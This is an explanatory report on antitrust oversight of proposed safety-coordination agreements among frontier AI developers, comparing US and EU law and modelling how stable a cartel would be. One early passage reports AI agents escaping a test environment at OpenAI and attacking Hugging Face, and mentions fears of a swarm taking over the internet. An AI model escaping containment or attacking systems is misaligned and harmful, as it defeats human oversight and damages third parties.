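# Which authority should police collusion among frontier AI developers

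## What collusion is, who builds frontier AI, and who could police it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Because they compete with one another, competition law (called antitrust in the United States) restricts what they may agree among themselves. Collusion is coordination between competitors, by agreement or knowing cooperation, that replaces their independent decisions on price, output, quality or innovation. Companies that collude usually hide it, but since September 2026 several chief executives of frontier developers have openly asked to coordinate on slowing down, because they think their products are becoming dangerous faster than anyone can make them safe. Some public body has to decide whether to allow this, and has to catch any ordinary cartel that uses safety as a cover. The candidates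 are the authorities that enforce competition law, a regulator for the AI industry, and the bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities.

### The pacing proposal

The request came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he believes has made progress drastically faster since the summer. Second, in July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. About 1,200 agents escaped and hundreds of them joined the attack, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a more capable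 swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio, in *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), complained that he never explains how he arrived at this concern.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
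2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, China above all.

"Pacing", in his usage, means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. He does not propose to halt training.

Competition law becomes relevant at the second step. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (CBS News) quoted the request, under which the government would not have to sit in on the talks but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Accounts differ on whether the industry wants permission only to talk or the much broader permission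 to agree on limits. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, understood Amodei to be asking for permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown itself. Amodei seems to prefer regulation to either kind of permission. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (The American Conservative) quoted him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, since it also binds those that would not volunteer.

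Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (now part of SpaceX, and often called SpaceXAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed "variations within hours", as Miller put it, but their positions differed considerably. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that Altman took up the first step by promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and that he welcomed a federal framework of safety standards. He added that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption to address safety. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but made no specific commitment for xAI. Hassabis expressed support, though Holland & Knight count only Altman and Musk as joining the call that day. The companies had also been in private contact. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed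 three days after the essay that OpenAI had already worked with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Critics thought the proposal could lead to a cartel. Il Foglio made the most precise argument, that a company that accepts a costly constraint gains an advantage if the state then imposes it on rivals who find it harder to bear. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that a commercial race makes the dangers worse but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the wish for an exemption a "ruse". *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported similar doubts among lawmakers, regulators and some smaller firms. Amodei had answered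 the general charge a month before the essay, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a revenue threshold. That is a fair reply about start-ups, but it doesn't address what the few companies above the threshold might arrange among themselves.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. The company itself will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90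 days. One would expect a gap of that size if waiting alone hurts a company, although he may have had other reasons for it.

### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

Anthropic did not need anyone's permission to delay for 14 days. If it had first got OpenAI and Google to promise to wait 14 days too, the delay would have been legally risky for all three companies.

The reason lies in what protects the customer. Suppose that two developers each improve their model every three months, and one of them moves to every six. Customers who want the better model go to the other developer, which has every reason to keep up its speed. The slow company pays for its own decision. Now suppose that both promise each other to move to six months. Customers get half the improvements for the same fee and have nowhere to go, and neither company loses anything. Competition law protects that possibility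 of going elsewhere. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American statute, accordingly prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and each of these takes at least two parties. (Separate rules restrain a single company with great market power, but they aim mainly at conduct that shuts rivals out.)

The case for coordination starts from the same facts. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The feature that attracts safety researchers to this plan is also what concerns competition lawyers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites work by Amanda Askell and others that treats safety as a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if all were careful, but each expects to lose by being careful alone. The harm that worries them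 would also fall largely on people who are not customers of any AI company, so customers' freedom to switch does little to prevent it. Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial cooperation.

A pause in AI training and a price cartel need the same kind of enforcement. In both, a participant can gain by secretly cheating, whether by undercutting the agreed price or by continuing to train, so the participants must watch one another and punish cheating. Felstead points out that commitment, notification, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause work, and would also prove that an agreement exists.

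Competitors can come to act alike in three ways, and the law treats them differently.

An **agreement** is a shared understanding of what each party will do. A nod over dinner is enough, without a signature or contract, if each party then relies on the other. The United States and Europe use different tests to decide whether an agreement is lawful, but most of those tests apply only if there was joint commitment or contact.

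Developers can engage in an **exchange of information** without promising each other anything. For example, one developer tells another when its next training run will start, and the other slows down because it now knows it has until spring. The exchange removes some of the uncertainty that kept both of them working fast. Authorities may treat it as evidence of a hidden agreement or as an offence in its own right. (EU law calls coordination that stops short of agreement a "concerted practice".) Private plans for future prices or releases are dangerous to share, while old or aggregated figures usually are not. A developer that shares a method for keeping an agent inside its test environment reveals little about its commercial plans, though it might reveal more by sharing the date by which it expects to have that method working.

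**Parallel conduct** requires no contact between companies. If Google reads in the newspaper that Anthropic has delayed a model, decides it is under less pressure to release its own and delays it too, their conduct is parallel but they have not colluded. Companies in a market with few sellers watch each other all the time, and American courts have held since the 1950s that acting alike is not enough to prove an agreement. Parallel conduct becomes suspicious when a company does something that would make no sense unless it knew what its rivals would do.

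The events of September do not clearly fit any one of these. Amodei made a public proposal, his rivals replied publicly, and at least three of the companies had been working together for weeks. Consumers who sued four developers on 18 September call this an agreement, but it could also be several companies announcing, one after another, what each meant to do anyway.

### The companies

The industry is small, and its members own parts of one another. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which that organisation and three others filed in a California court in November, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as the five "Frontier AI Companies". The consumers who sued in September left out Meta, and the newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks only Anthropic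 and OpenAI lead the field. A few of the industry's investors also rent out computing power. The newsletter AI Central reports in *The “Safety” Cartel* that Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, with rights to its intellectual property through 2032 and a share of its revenue through 2030. It also reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, booked about $28.7 billion in unrealised gains related to AI in the same quarter. Those figures come from one newsletter and deserve some caution, but the pattern is well known. Google competes with Anthropic, holds shares in it and sells it computing power. Amazon and Microsoft develop their own models and also supply the cloud services on which Anthropic and OpenAI run theirs. A company in that position has a financial interest in a rival's success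 and learns something about the rival's plans through ordinary business, without any meeting.

### What they could coordinate

Developers could coordinate on prices, on compute, or on the pace of development and release.

Collusion in its familiar form concerns prices, such as the monthly subscription for a chatbot or the fee a business pays for each unit of text a model processes. The waiver Amodei described covers conversations about safety, so it would not cover an understanding about fees.

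Compute is the computing power developers need to train and run their models. Rivals might divide up suppliers, or agree not to bid against each other for chips and data centres, as buyers' cartels do in other trades. They might also agree to cap how much compute each uses in training. Holland & Knight list such a cap among the limits Amodei suggested, along with limits on the structure of training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. An agreement about compute can therefore serve to save money or to slow everyone down, and the two may look similar from outside.

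The September proposal concerns the pace of development or release. An agreement on pace, or pacing agreement, could set a checkpoint at which a model that shows a certain dangerous ability must pass certain safety tests before its developer trains it further or releases it. It could also fix dates or waiting periods. Pace is hard to separate from price. CBS News reported that the consumers in the September suit claim a slowdown makes a paid subscription worth less, and a worse product at the same fee is effectively a price increase.

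### Who could police it

Britain has all three kinds of authority, though so far none of the middle kind for AI.

A competition authority enforces competition law across the whole economy. Britain's is the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); the United States has two, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. The CMA relies mostly on evidence that companies leave behind. It can demand documents, question staff and search offices, and its cases often begin with a confession, since the first member to report a cartel can escape the fine. It can order companies to end an agreement and fine each of them up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. It does not test AI models for dangerous capabilities, so if two developers said they had held back their models because both were good at writing malware, the CMA would need someone else to check whether that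 was true.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is a sector regulator, meaning it licenses or supervises one industry. Financial firms need its permission to operate and report to it continuously, so it can see a practice developing before anyone complains. It can attach conditions to a licence, withdraw it, and impose fines. Since 2015 the FCA has also had concurrent powers, which let it apply competition law to financial services alongside the CMA. Amodei's idea of embedded evaluators comes from financial supervision. Holland & Knight note that American bank supervisors have desks inside the largest banks and broad access to their data and staff. Frontier AI has had no such regulator. Felstead observed in June 2026 that Anthropic itself saw no institution with both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous to build or deploy.

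AI safety bodies test the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, tests whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, often before its release. It depends on access that developers grant voluntarily, and as of September 2026 it had no statutory power to stop a release or fine anyone. Some safety bodies have more power. The EU AI Office, for example, works under a statute that provides for fines. But staff who test models do not ordinarily read price lists, cloud contracts or messages between executives. They might find that a model was dangerous enough to justify a delay and never learn that its developer had agreed with a rival on how long to delay.

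Amodei's embedded evaluators are private organisations, not an authority of any of these kinds, and they can only report what they find. They include Accenture, which Anthropic will pay $1 billion over five years according to The American Conservative, and the research group METR. With full access, they could see more of a developer's daily work than any public body now does. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that they have full access, because the developers also have intellectual property to protect.

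## How the law separates a cartel from permitted cooperation

An authority that discovers a deal between two developers must still show that the deal is illegal, because rivals often cooperate lawfully. Carmakers, for example, agree on a common fuel nozzle, and banks agree on the format of a payment message. American and European courts use different tests to distinguish this kind of cooperation from a cartel, and a company that defends a deal on safety grounds has to make that argument under the test that applies.

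### The American test

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the plaintiff, whether the government or a customer claiming damages, must first prove that there was an agreement. A plaintiff without an email or a confession must rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a meeting shortly before several companies changed their conduct at the same time.

The agreement must also restrain trade unreasonably, a requirement the statute doesn't state. The statute outlaws "every" contract in restraint of trade, but the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) that Congress cannot have meant this, since every contract restrains somebody. Courts therefore sort agreements into two categories.

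Some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their effects. Holland & Knight list price fixing, market division, bid rigging and limits on output as examples, and trace this "per se" rule to a 1940 Supreme Court judgment. A defendant cannot escape the rule by showing that the fixed price was fair. In a 1984 case that Felstead quotes, the Court explained that such agreements are so likely to harm competition that judges ordinarily condemn them without studying each one. A joint pause in AI development might count as a limit on output, which is the main American objection to it.

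Other agreements come under the rule of reason, which weighs harm to competition against benefits to competition. The Supreme Court has organised the weighing into three steps. Crowell & Moring's *NCAA v. Alston Signals Peril for the NCAA's Amateurism Defense* finds them in a judgment of 2018 and expects *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) to become the standard reference. In *Alston*, student athletes sued the association that runs American college sport over its limits on what colleges could give them:

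1. The students had to show that the limits had a substantial anticompetitive effect, and did so, as Ballard Spahr (2021) reports.
2. The burden then passed to the association, which had to show a justification.
3. Even a good justification would not have ended the case, as Hovenkamp (2021), in *Alston Antitrust Case*, explains. The students could still win by showing that less restrictive rules would serve the same purpose, and they won on this point.

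The third step is more favorable to defendants than it sounds. Constantine Cannon's *Supreme Court Slams NCAA's Procompetitive Rationale in Unanimous Ruling* notes that some courts used to make the defendant prove it had chosen the least restrictive means. The plaintiff must now show that the restraint is "patently and inexplicably stricter" than necessary.

The college rules amounted to price fixing, as Ballard Spahr observe, and the Court still gave them the full rule of reason. Teams have to agree on some things if there is to be a league at all, so even an agreement about pay deserved a closer look. The form of an agreement therefore doesn't wholly settle which category it belongs to. For pacing agreements, Holland & Knight call the choice "outcome-determinative", because a defendant under the per se rule never gets to present its justification. (Courts also take what they call a "quick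 look", a shortened rule of reason, when the harm is obvious but the per se rule seems too harsh.)

A restraint that would be illegal on its own can be lawful as part of a larger project. Lawyers call this an ancillary restraint. In the classic example, an English case of 1711, a man sold his bakery and promised not to compete with the buyer. The promise deprived the public of a possible competitor, but it was limited in time and area, and a bakery is worth much less if its former owner can reopen across the street. In 1898 Judge Taft, later Chief Justice, used the same idea to separate promises that serve a legitimate transaction from bare agreements on price, which he refused to uphold however reasonable the price. Two companies that build a testing laboratory together may likewise promise not to exploit each other's confidential results, but sharing the laboratory would not entitle them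 to agree to charge the same fees for everything else.

### The engineers who pleaded public safety

The Supreme Court's 1978 judgment in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States is the leading American authority on whether danger to the public can justify an agreement between competitors. The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed bridges, factories and office buildings for a fee. It did not set their fees, but its 1964 code of ethics forbade them to quote a client a price until the client had chosen an engineer. The client chose on background and reputation, then negotiated a fee. If they could not agree, the client could drop that engineer and start again with another. An engineer whose client insisted on comparing prices had to withdraw from the job.

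The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the essential facts but defended itself on safety grounds. It argued that a wasteful structure is cheaper and easier to design than an efficient one, so an engineer who has to win work with a low bid will skimp on the design. A client who always chose the lowest bidder, it said, would eventually get something dangerous. The trial court made no finding on whether this had ever happened, and the Supreme Court took the case to decide whether the trial court should have made one.

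The Supreme Court held that there was no need. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only how an agreement affects competition, not every reasonable argument for it. The defence counted against the Society, since a ban on bidding could protect quality only by keeping fees up. Congress had decided in passing the Sherman Act that competition improves "quality, service, safety, and durability" as well as price, and no court could reopen that decision for one industry. The justices were also concerned that an exception for dangerous products would come close to repealing the statute, since cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all do serious harm if badly made. An industry that believes it is a special case should seek an exemption from Congress, which had already granted them to farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

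The Society made two other arguments that anyone hoping to slow an industry down might reuse. It claimed to regulate only the timing of competition, because engineer and client were free to bargain later. The Court answered that bargaining between one seller and one buyer is no substitute for competition between sellers. The Society also pointed out that Congress had told federal agencies to choose engineers by much the same method. The Court replied that this showed only that a buyer may decide not to shop on price, and that it gave sellers no right to make that decision for every other buyer.

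### How far the engineers' case reaches

Read broadly, the judgment bars any appeal to safety. One antitrust expert whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) comes close to this view, saying that the case "arguably" prevents authorities from weighing safety benefits against lost competition, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do so anyway. *Alston* gives the broad reading some support. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston*, the Court noted there that it has consistently refused to exempt organisations merely because their restraints "serve uniquely important social objectives".

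A narrower reading fits the text of the judgment better. In its own summary, the Court rejected a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". In a footnote, it approved earlier decisions that upheld safety-related limits on the marketing of a product. Those limits had no anticompetitive effect and were ancillary to the seller's aim of protecting the public from harm, or itself from liability. The Court also allowed the Society to propose a guideline confined to preventing deceptively low bids. The actual ban applied whether the project was simple or complex and whether the client was expert or naive. The Society could defend it only by arguing that competition was bad for engineering.

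Companies can still defend an agreement on safety grounds if they argue that its safety benefits also help competition. For example, if buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, the makers might agree on a common test and publish the results, so that buyers can compare products and safer ones start to win customers. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition, provided that the procedure keeps interested members from rigging it. Makers of steel electrical conduit had rigged the procedure in that case by packing a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted down plastic conduit. One of the Chamber's experts warned against a general exemption with this sort of episode in mind, though another thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with AI safety under existing law.

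Even under the narrow reading, competitors cannot defend an agreement to compete less by arguing that they would all have been careless without it. The usual case for pacing AI development is uncomfortably close to that argument.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Rehnquist, thought in 1978 that the majority had left too little room for professional rules that limit competition but have other benefits. A medical association that sets minimum standards of competence, for example, may reduce the number of doctors and may be right to do so. Blackmun would have left open whether such benefits can ever count for the professions. He still voted against the Society because its ban was far broader than its reason justified. Engineers could not quote prices even when a client had given several of them complete information about a project. His opinion is not the law, but it suggests that a more sympathetic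 court might want a rule to be no broader than the danger it addresses.

Felstead also suggests that a court might treat a monitored pause triggered by a failed test more leniently, because the worst harm from frontier AI would fall largely on people who are not customers. But he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

### Article 101

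Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements, concerted practices and decisions of trade associations that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which have no counterpart in the wording of the Sherman Act. In *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026), a dispute about football agents, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the article applies to any entity that offers goods or services on a market, regardless of its legal status or whether it seeks a profit, so a charitable parent or a public-benefit mission does not exempt a developer.

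An authority can prove its case by showing a restriction by object, which is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that the authority doesn't have to prove its effects. A price cartel is the standard example. Otherwise, the authority must show a restriction by effect, which means working out what prices, quality or innovation would have been without the agreement.

The first route resembles the American per se rule, but European courts look at the agreement's content, aims and context before they classify it, and the companies may still try to justify it afterwards. Good motives don't prevent the classification. Irish beef processors, whose industry had too many slaughterhouses, planned to pay some processors to leave it. In 2008 the Court of Justice treated the plan as a restriction by object, even though the processors wanted to rescue the industry from a crisis.

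Companies can save a restrictive agreement if it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3):

1. The agreement improves the production or distribution of goods, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Each restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not make it possible to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

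The companies bear the burden of proof on all four conditions. Safety fits best under the first two, as technical progress that consumers share in. This route is more promising than the American one because the companies don't have to present the benefit as an increase in competition. The fourth condition is a problem, though, in an industry with about five leading companies. An agreement that binds all of them may leave no competition in whatever it covers, but one that excludes some may not improve safety.

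Under EU law's own doctrine of ancillary restraints, a restraint falls outside Article 101(1) if the main project would be impossible without it, but not if the project would only be harder or less profitable.

### Rules in the public interest

A separate line of cases lets some rules escape Article 101(1) because they serve the public interest. It began in 2002 with *Wouters*, a challenge to a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule restricted competition, but the Court of Justice accepted that the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of the profession. Four years later, in *Meca-Medina*, the Court applied the same reasoning to the Olympic anti-doping rules. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2024) points out that the Court refused to give "purely sporting" rules blanket immunity and made the sports bodies justify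 them.

The Court of Justice restated the conditions on 9 July 2026 in *ROGON*. The rule must pursue a legitimate objective in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive, the means must be genuinely necessary, and any accompanying restriction must go no further than necessary. This looks like the safety defence that the American engineers were refused.

The exception may not cover an agreement between companies. The German court that referred the *ROGON* dispute observed that it had so far covered only rules that professional bodies made under powers conferred by law and rules by which sports bodies ran their own sport. The Court of Justice's restatement of the exception refers to agreements between undertakings in general, so a private safety agreement isn't excluded in principle, but applying the exception to one would be new.

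The Court of Justice of the European Union set a more serious limit on the *Wouters* exception in *European Superleague Company*, decided on 21 December 2023. A group of leading football clubs had planned their own competition. FIFA and UEFA, which govern world and European football, required prior approval for such competitions, and clubs and players who joined one without it faced sanctions. The Court treated both bodies as undertakings because they sell football competitions as well as regulate them. It found that approval rules without transparent and objective criteria restrict competition by object, and it held that the *Wouters* exception cannot apply to conduct that is harmful by its very nature. As Wolters Kluwer's *EU Court of Justice Delineates the Scope of the Wouters Exception* explains, a court must now ask whether an agreement is a restriction by object before it considers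 the exception. If it is, the companies can justify the agreement only under the four conditions of Article 101(3).

The classification is therefore decisive, and able lawyers can disagree about it. Advocate General Rantos, who advised the Court in the case, had classed the football rules as restrictive only by effect. *European Super League Company and the (New) Law of European Football* reports that he would have upheld them because they protected sporting merit and solidarity between clubs.

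A government can avoid this problem by making the rule itself or delegating the task. Under *ROGON*, binding rules fall outside competition law if the body making them exercises a regulatory power expressly conferred by a member state, acts in the general interest and remains under that state's effective control. The German football federation had no such authorisation. The US Supreme Court similarly referred arguments like those of the American engineers to Congress.

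### Two agreements to hold back cleaner cars

Neither the engineers nor the football bodies had agreed to slow a technology down. Governments have twice accused carmakers of doing so.

The American case grew out of cooperation that the government wanted. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that Washington had encouraged carmakers to develop antipollution devices together, because exhaust fumes caused about 60 percent of the country's air pollution. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used the cooperation to delay such devices since 1953. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California described the claim as a conspiracy under Section 1 to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing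 the equipment, and in buying patents on it. A carmaker that knows its rivals won't introduce a cleaner engine has less reason to develop one itself.

A grand jury had already investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone. The civil suit ended on 29 October 1969 in a consent decree, a settlement that the court turns into an order. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. Several states, counties and cities tried to join the case and block the settlement, because a judgment against the carmakers would have helped them claim triple damages, but the judge kept them out. The private suits did not establish much about the delay either. In the 1973 ruling *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the court noted that the plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue.

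The original decree barred the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). The modified decree, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association* (1982), allowed the companies to do otherwise lawful joint research on the devices, but barred them from agreeing to delay installing them and from restraining each other's decisions about installation dates. That distinction may be useful elsewhere, but the case is a weak precedent because it settled before any court decided whether the government's theory was right.

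The European Commission went further on 8 July 2021, when it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for limiting competition on cleaning diesel exhaust. Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more fluid removes more of the gases but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held frequent technical meetings about this technology between 25 June 2009 and 1 October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). They agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, which assured each company that the others would not clean exhaust much better than the law required. Margrethe Vestager, then competition commissioner, said in a statement carried by EU Reporter that the companies had the technology to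 do better but avoided competing on it. She described the case as "legitimate technical cooperation" that "went wrong".

The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, under the treaty's example of limiting technical development. The fines totaled €875,189,000, and the Commission had never before fined companies solely for restricting a technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). Volkswagen's share was €502 million and BMW's about €373 million, according to La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules*. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case* adds that the Commission gave all the carmakers a 20 percent reduction because the theory was new.

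BMW settled but didn't accept that it had done any harm. BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* (2021) said that the talks had no influence on its product decisions and called the case "uncharted territory" for antitrust law. A restriction by object doesn't require proof of harm, so the lack of influence would not have been enough to clear the company. Because BMW settled, no court tested its claim about uncharted territory. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were harmless, including a standard filler neck for the tank and joint work on dosing software.

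Both cases support the idea that rivals can form a cartel over the pace of technology without mentioning price. They are less helpful on motive, because the carmakers were accused of holding back equipment that protected the public, whereas AI developers who slowed down together would hold back their main product and claim that this protected the public.

### The two tests side by side

| | United States: Section 1 of the Sherman Act | European Union: Article 101 |
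|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | An agreement that restrains trade unreasonably | An agreement, concerted practice or association decision that restricts competition by object or effect |
| When effects need no proof | Per se rule: price fixing, market division, bid rigging and limits on output. The court hears no justification. | Restriction by object. The companies may still rely on Article 101(3). |
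| Who bears the burden otherwise | The plaintiff shows harm to competition, the defendant shows a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff may then show that a less restrictive rule would do. | The authority or claimant shows the restrictive effect. The companies prove all four conditions of Article 101(3). |
| Limits within a joint project | Lawful if the project reasonably needs them | Outside Article 101(1) if the project would be impossible without them |
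| Whether safety counts | Not as an argument that competition is dangerous. It may count where it improves competition or explains an ancillary restraint. | Yes, as a benefit under Article 101(3). Under *Wouters* only if the agreement is not a restriction by object. |
| Who can allow more | Congress, by statute | The EU legislature, or a member state that confers regulatory power and keeps effective control |

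## Prices and compute: how collusion would work and how it is detected

The German carmakers held back on exhaust cleaning for five years, although any of them could have sold a cleaner car. Each member of a cartel can gain by cheating on the others, and the standard economic explanation for why members still cooperate is that each one calculates whether cheating is worthwhile. Applied to frontier developers, this reasoning suggests that it would be fairly easy to collude on a price and very hard to collude on a secret limit on training.

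### When collusion holds

Suppose several companies have agreed on a high price. A company that keeps to the agreement earns its collusive profit, C, in every period. If it undercuts the others, it earns a larger deviation profit, X, until they react by ending their cooperation, and only a punishment profit, P, after that. Let d be the weight the company puts on next period's profit. If a dollar next period is worth 90 cents to it today, d is 0.9.

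Keeping to the agreement is worth C + dC + d²C and so on, which adds up to C / (1 − d). Cheating is worth X once and P ever after, or X + dP / (1 − d). The company therefore has no reason to cheat as long as

C / (1 − d) ≥ X + dP / (1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) and rearranging gives the condition for stable collusion:

d ≥ (X − C) / (X − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating. Members need less patience to keep colluding if that gain is small or the punishment is severe.

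In the simplest case, n equal companies sell the same product and compete only on price. Suppose the market yields $100 million in profit a month at the cartel's price, so each member earns $100/n million. A company that undercuts the rest by a cent takes the whole $100 million, but the price war that follows leaves everyone with no profit. The condition becomes d ≥ (100 − 100/n) / 100, which is 1 − 1/n. Four companies earn $25 million each and need d to be at least 0.75. Eight companies earn $12.5 million each and need d to be at least 0.875, because each gains more by cheating and gives up less future profit.

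A "period" here is the time rivals need to react to a price cut, and its length matters more than the number of companies. Suppose a company values a dollar of profit a year from now at 80 cents. If its rivals respond to a price cut within a month, d is about 0.98, and even eight companies can collude comfortably. If they take a year to find out, d is 0.8, which is just about high enough for four companies to collude but too low for eight.

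Suppose instead that four developers agree to limit their training rather than fix a price. One secretly trains a much better model, releases it and takes the whole market for the six months its rivals need to nearly catch up. Over six months, d is about 0.89. The cheat has meanwhile used its better model to build the next one, so it keeps some of its lead and still earns $20 million a month after its rivals retaliate. The threshold is now (100 − 25) / (100 − 20), or about 0.94, and the agreement fails because d is lower. If the lasting lead were worth $25 million a month, as much as a share of the cartel, the threshold would reach 1, and no company that prefers money now to money later would keep to the agreement.

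A limit on compute therefore needs verification. If outsiders can spot a forbidden training run in its first month, rivals restart their own training before the cheating developer gains a lead it can keep. The reaction time shrinks, P falls back towards zero, and the agreement becomes about as stable as one on price. Price cartels can often do without inspectors because customers tell each seller what the others charge.

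These figures are invented, and real developers are neither equal nor interchangeable. They are also short of compute, which can make collusion easier or harder to sustain. A developer that can serve only twice its present customers is less tempted to cheat, because it would earn $50 million by doing so, not $100 million. But its rivals also lack the compute to start much of a price war. If the war leaves everyone with $10 million a month, the threshold is 0.625, well below the textbook figure for four companies. If it leaves them with $20 million, the threshold is 0.83. The condition shows only when an agreement could last, not whether anyone has made one.

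### Ways of colluding on price

Developers publish what they charge businesses per token, the unit of text that a model processes (roughly three-quarters of a word). Everyone can see a cut in the list price the same day, so rivals can respond very quickly. That favours collusion, but customers also need public prices, and an authority could hardly object to developers publishing them.

List prices also don't fully determine what customers pay. Large customers negotiate discounts that rivals don't see. Two models may use very different numbers of tokens for the same task, so equal prices per token can produce different bills. A developer that has promised not to cut its price can also still offer a better model at that price. A cartel would therefore have to agree on discounts and quality too, and an agreement on quality starts to look like an agreement on the pace of development.

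Shared ownership gives a developer a reason to compete less aggressively with a rival, even without an agreement. AI Central makes this point about the stakes that Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet hold. If Google received a fifth of Anthropic's profit (an illustrative figure), colluding in the four-company market would bring it $25 million of its own and $5 million through Anthropic. Under the condition above, Google's threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.70. But Anthropic owns no part of Google, so its threshold would stay at 0.75, and a cartel needs all its members to cooperate. One-sided ownership therefore probably does more to weaken ordinary competition than to sustain a cartel.

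The most detailed evidence on these ties is in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The staff read contracts and internal documents that the companies had to hand over, but withheld the names of the companies behind many of them. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, dissents in part from the report. Ferguson has since become the FTC's chairman.

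According to one document in the report, executives of one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer. Another cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were good enough. So an investment can remove a potential competitor or help create one, without the cloud company needing to promise its partner anything.

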